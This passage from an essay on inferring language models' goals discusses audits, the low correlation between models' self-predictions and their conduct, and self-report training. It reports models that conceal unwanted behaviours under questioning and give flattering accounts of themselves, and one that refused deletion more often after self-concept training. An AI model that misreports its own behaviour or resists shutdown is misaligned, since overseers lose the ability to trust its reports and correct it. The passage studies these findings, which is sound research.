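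Audits are easier than the coin question in one important way, because the investigators know there is something to find. The researchers chose a behaviour and checked that each model showed it before the search began. In the coin case, nobody gave the agent a goal that could serve as the correct answer, so an investigator who said that the agent pursued the right-hand end could check this only by looking at the agent itself.

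Even in an audit, the researchers' intentions don't determine which goal a model has. Someone might try to train a model to exploit reward models and end up with one that merely flatters people. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues therefore tested their model in new situations, and its behaviour there made their label correct. A failed audit doesn't show that a model has no particular goal, since the investigators in these experiments often missed behaviours that were certainly present.

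### What a model's statements are worth

Just as Quine's linguist asked speakers what they would assent to, we can ask a language model whether it wants to do the task or to please the grader. A model will usually reply that it wants to do the task well, but its training has shaped this reply too. A model that pursues the task can truthfully give this reply, but one that pursues approval also has reason to give it, because graders like to hear it.

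Both goals therefore explain the answer. As with the maze agents' choices, the answer favours one goal only to the extent that it is more probable under that goal than under the other. Suppose that a model whose goal is the task would give the reassuring answer 99 percent of the time, and a model whose goal is approval would give it 97 percent of the time. The answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the task by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. An admission that the model wants approval would be more informative. Its probability would be 1 percent if the goal were the task and 3 percent if it were approval, so it would triple the odds in favour of approval.

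A model's statements would be better evidence if whatever guides its conduct also produced them. A person who says she is going to the station usually says so because of the same plan that takes her there. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models by comparing what models said they would do with what they did.

The study used nine tests of behaviour, including giving in to pushback from users, lying under pressure and breaking rules. The twelve entries came from six laboratories and included three leading models, each tested with and without reasoning before it answered. For each situation, the study compared how often a model behaved in a certain way with the model's prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions followed the measured rates perfectly, and 0 that they were no use.

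| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
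| The measured conduct of other models | 0.53 |

The models' answers showed some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but very little of it was specific to the model answering. When the question was about "you" instead of AI agents in general, the answers mainly became more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for a generic agent. The leading models were no better than smaller ones at recognizing their own tendencies.

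Similarity between the models does not fully explain the poor result. In two of the tests, which measured how agents kept to a policy, much of the variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have made the models' accounts of themselves more accurate. Those accounts correlated with the models' conduct at only 0.01 and 0.08.

Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked for predictions of behaviour, which are more specific than statements about goals. The test closest to a question about goals presented a choice as a conflict between values that the model had stated, and it gave a correlation of 0.09. Asking which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour worked better, at 0.22, perhaps because the model didn't have to admit to a high rate. They also mention earlier studies in which stated preferences predicted conduct in particular settings, so the evidence is against relying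 on such statements in general, but it doesn't show that they are always worthless.

Training can also change what a model says about a behaviour without removing the behaviour. The models in *AuditBench* often admitted their unwanted behaviours when first asked about them. After further training to resist such questions, they admitted the behaviours much less often but still showed them. A denial from one of these models was therefore evidence of the further training, but only weak evidence about how the model behaved.

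Some researchers try to improve the reports by training a small addition to the network that makes it describe its own behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, point out that without such an addition, fine-tuned models tend to make general claims about being helpful and harmless. They tested an existing method of this kind on seven behaviours. Its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, and where it failed, the model confidently reported behaviours it did not have. Their own method found all seven and produced about half as many false reports. But it relies on the examples that taught the model the behaviour, so it would be harder to use when nobody knows which examples those were.

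A model's admission that it secretly wants approval is not conclusive evidence that it does. The admission might come from whatever guides the model's behavior, or the model might have made it up because it was asked to confess. Researchers could check by comparing the admission with what the model does when the task calls for one answer and approval calls for another. But anyone who can observe that behavior already has better evidence than the admission.

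Training a model on statements about itself can also change its conduct. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models only on descriptions of what they were, with no preferences, intentions or actions in the examples. One model learned to say "I am my parameters, and I end when that tensor no longer exists." (A tensor is an array of numbers, here the network's weights.) The model then refused proposals to delete it more often than it had before the training.

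The models often became more willing to accept changes to things their descriptions had left out, so they had not become more self-protective in general. What they had learned to say about themselves affected their choices in situations the training had not covered. If the same holds for goals, a model trained to say it cares about the task might come to act more as if it did. Its statement would then match its behavior, even though the statement was not accurate when the model first made it.
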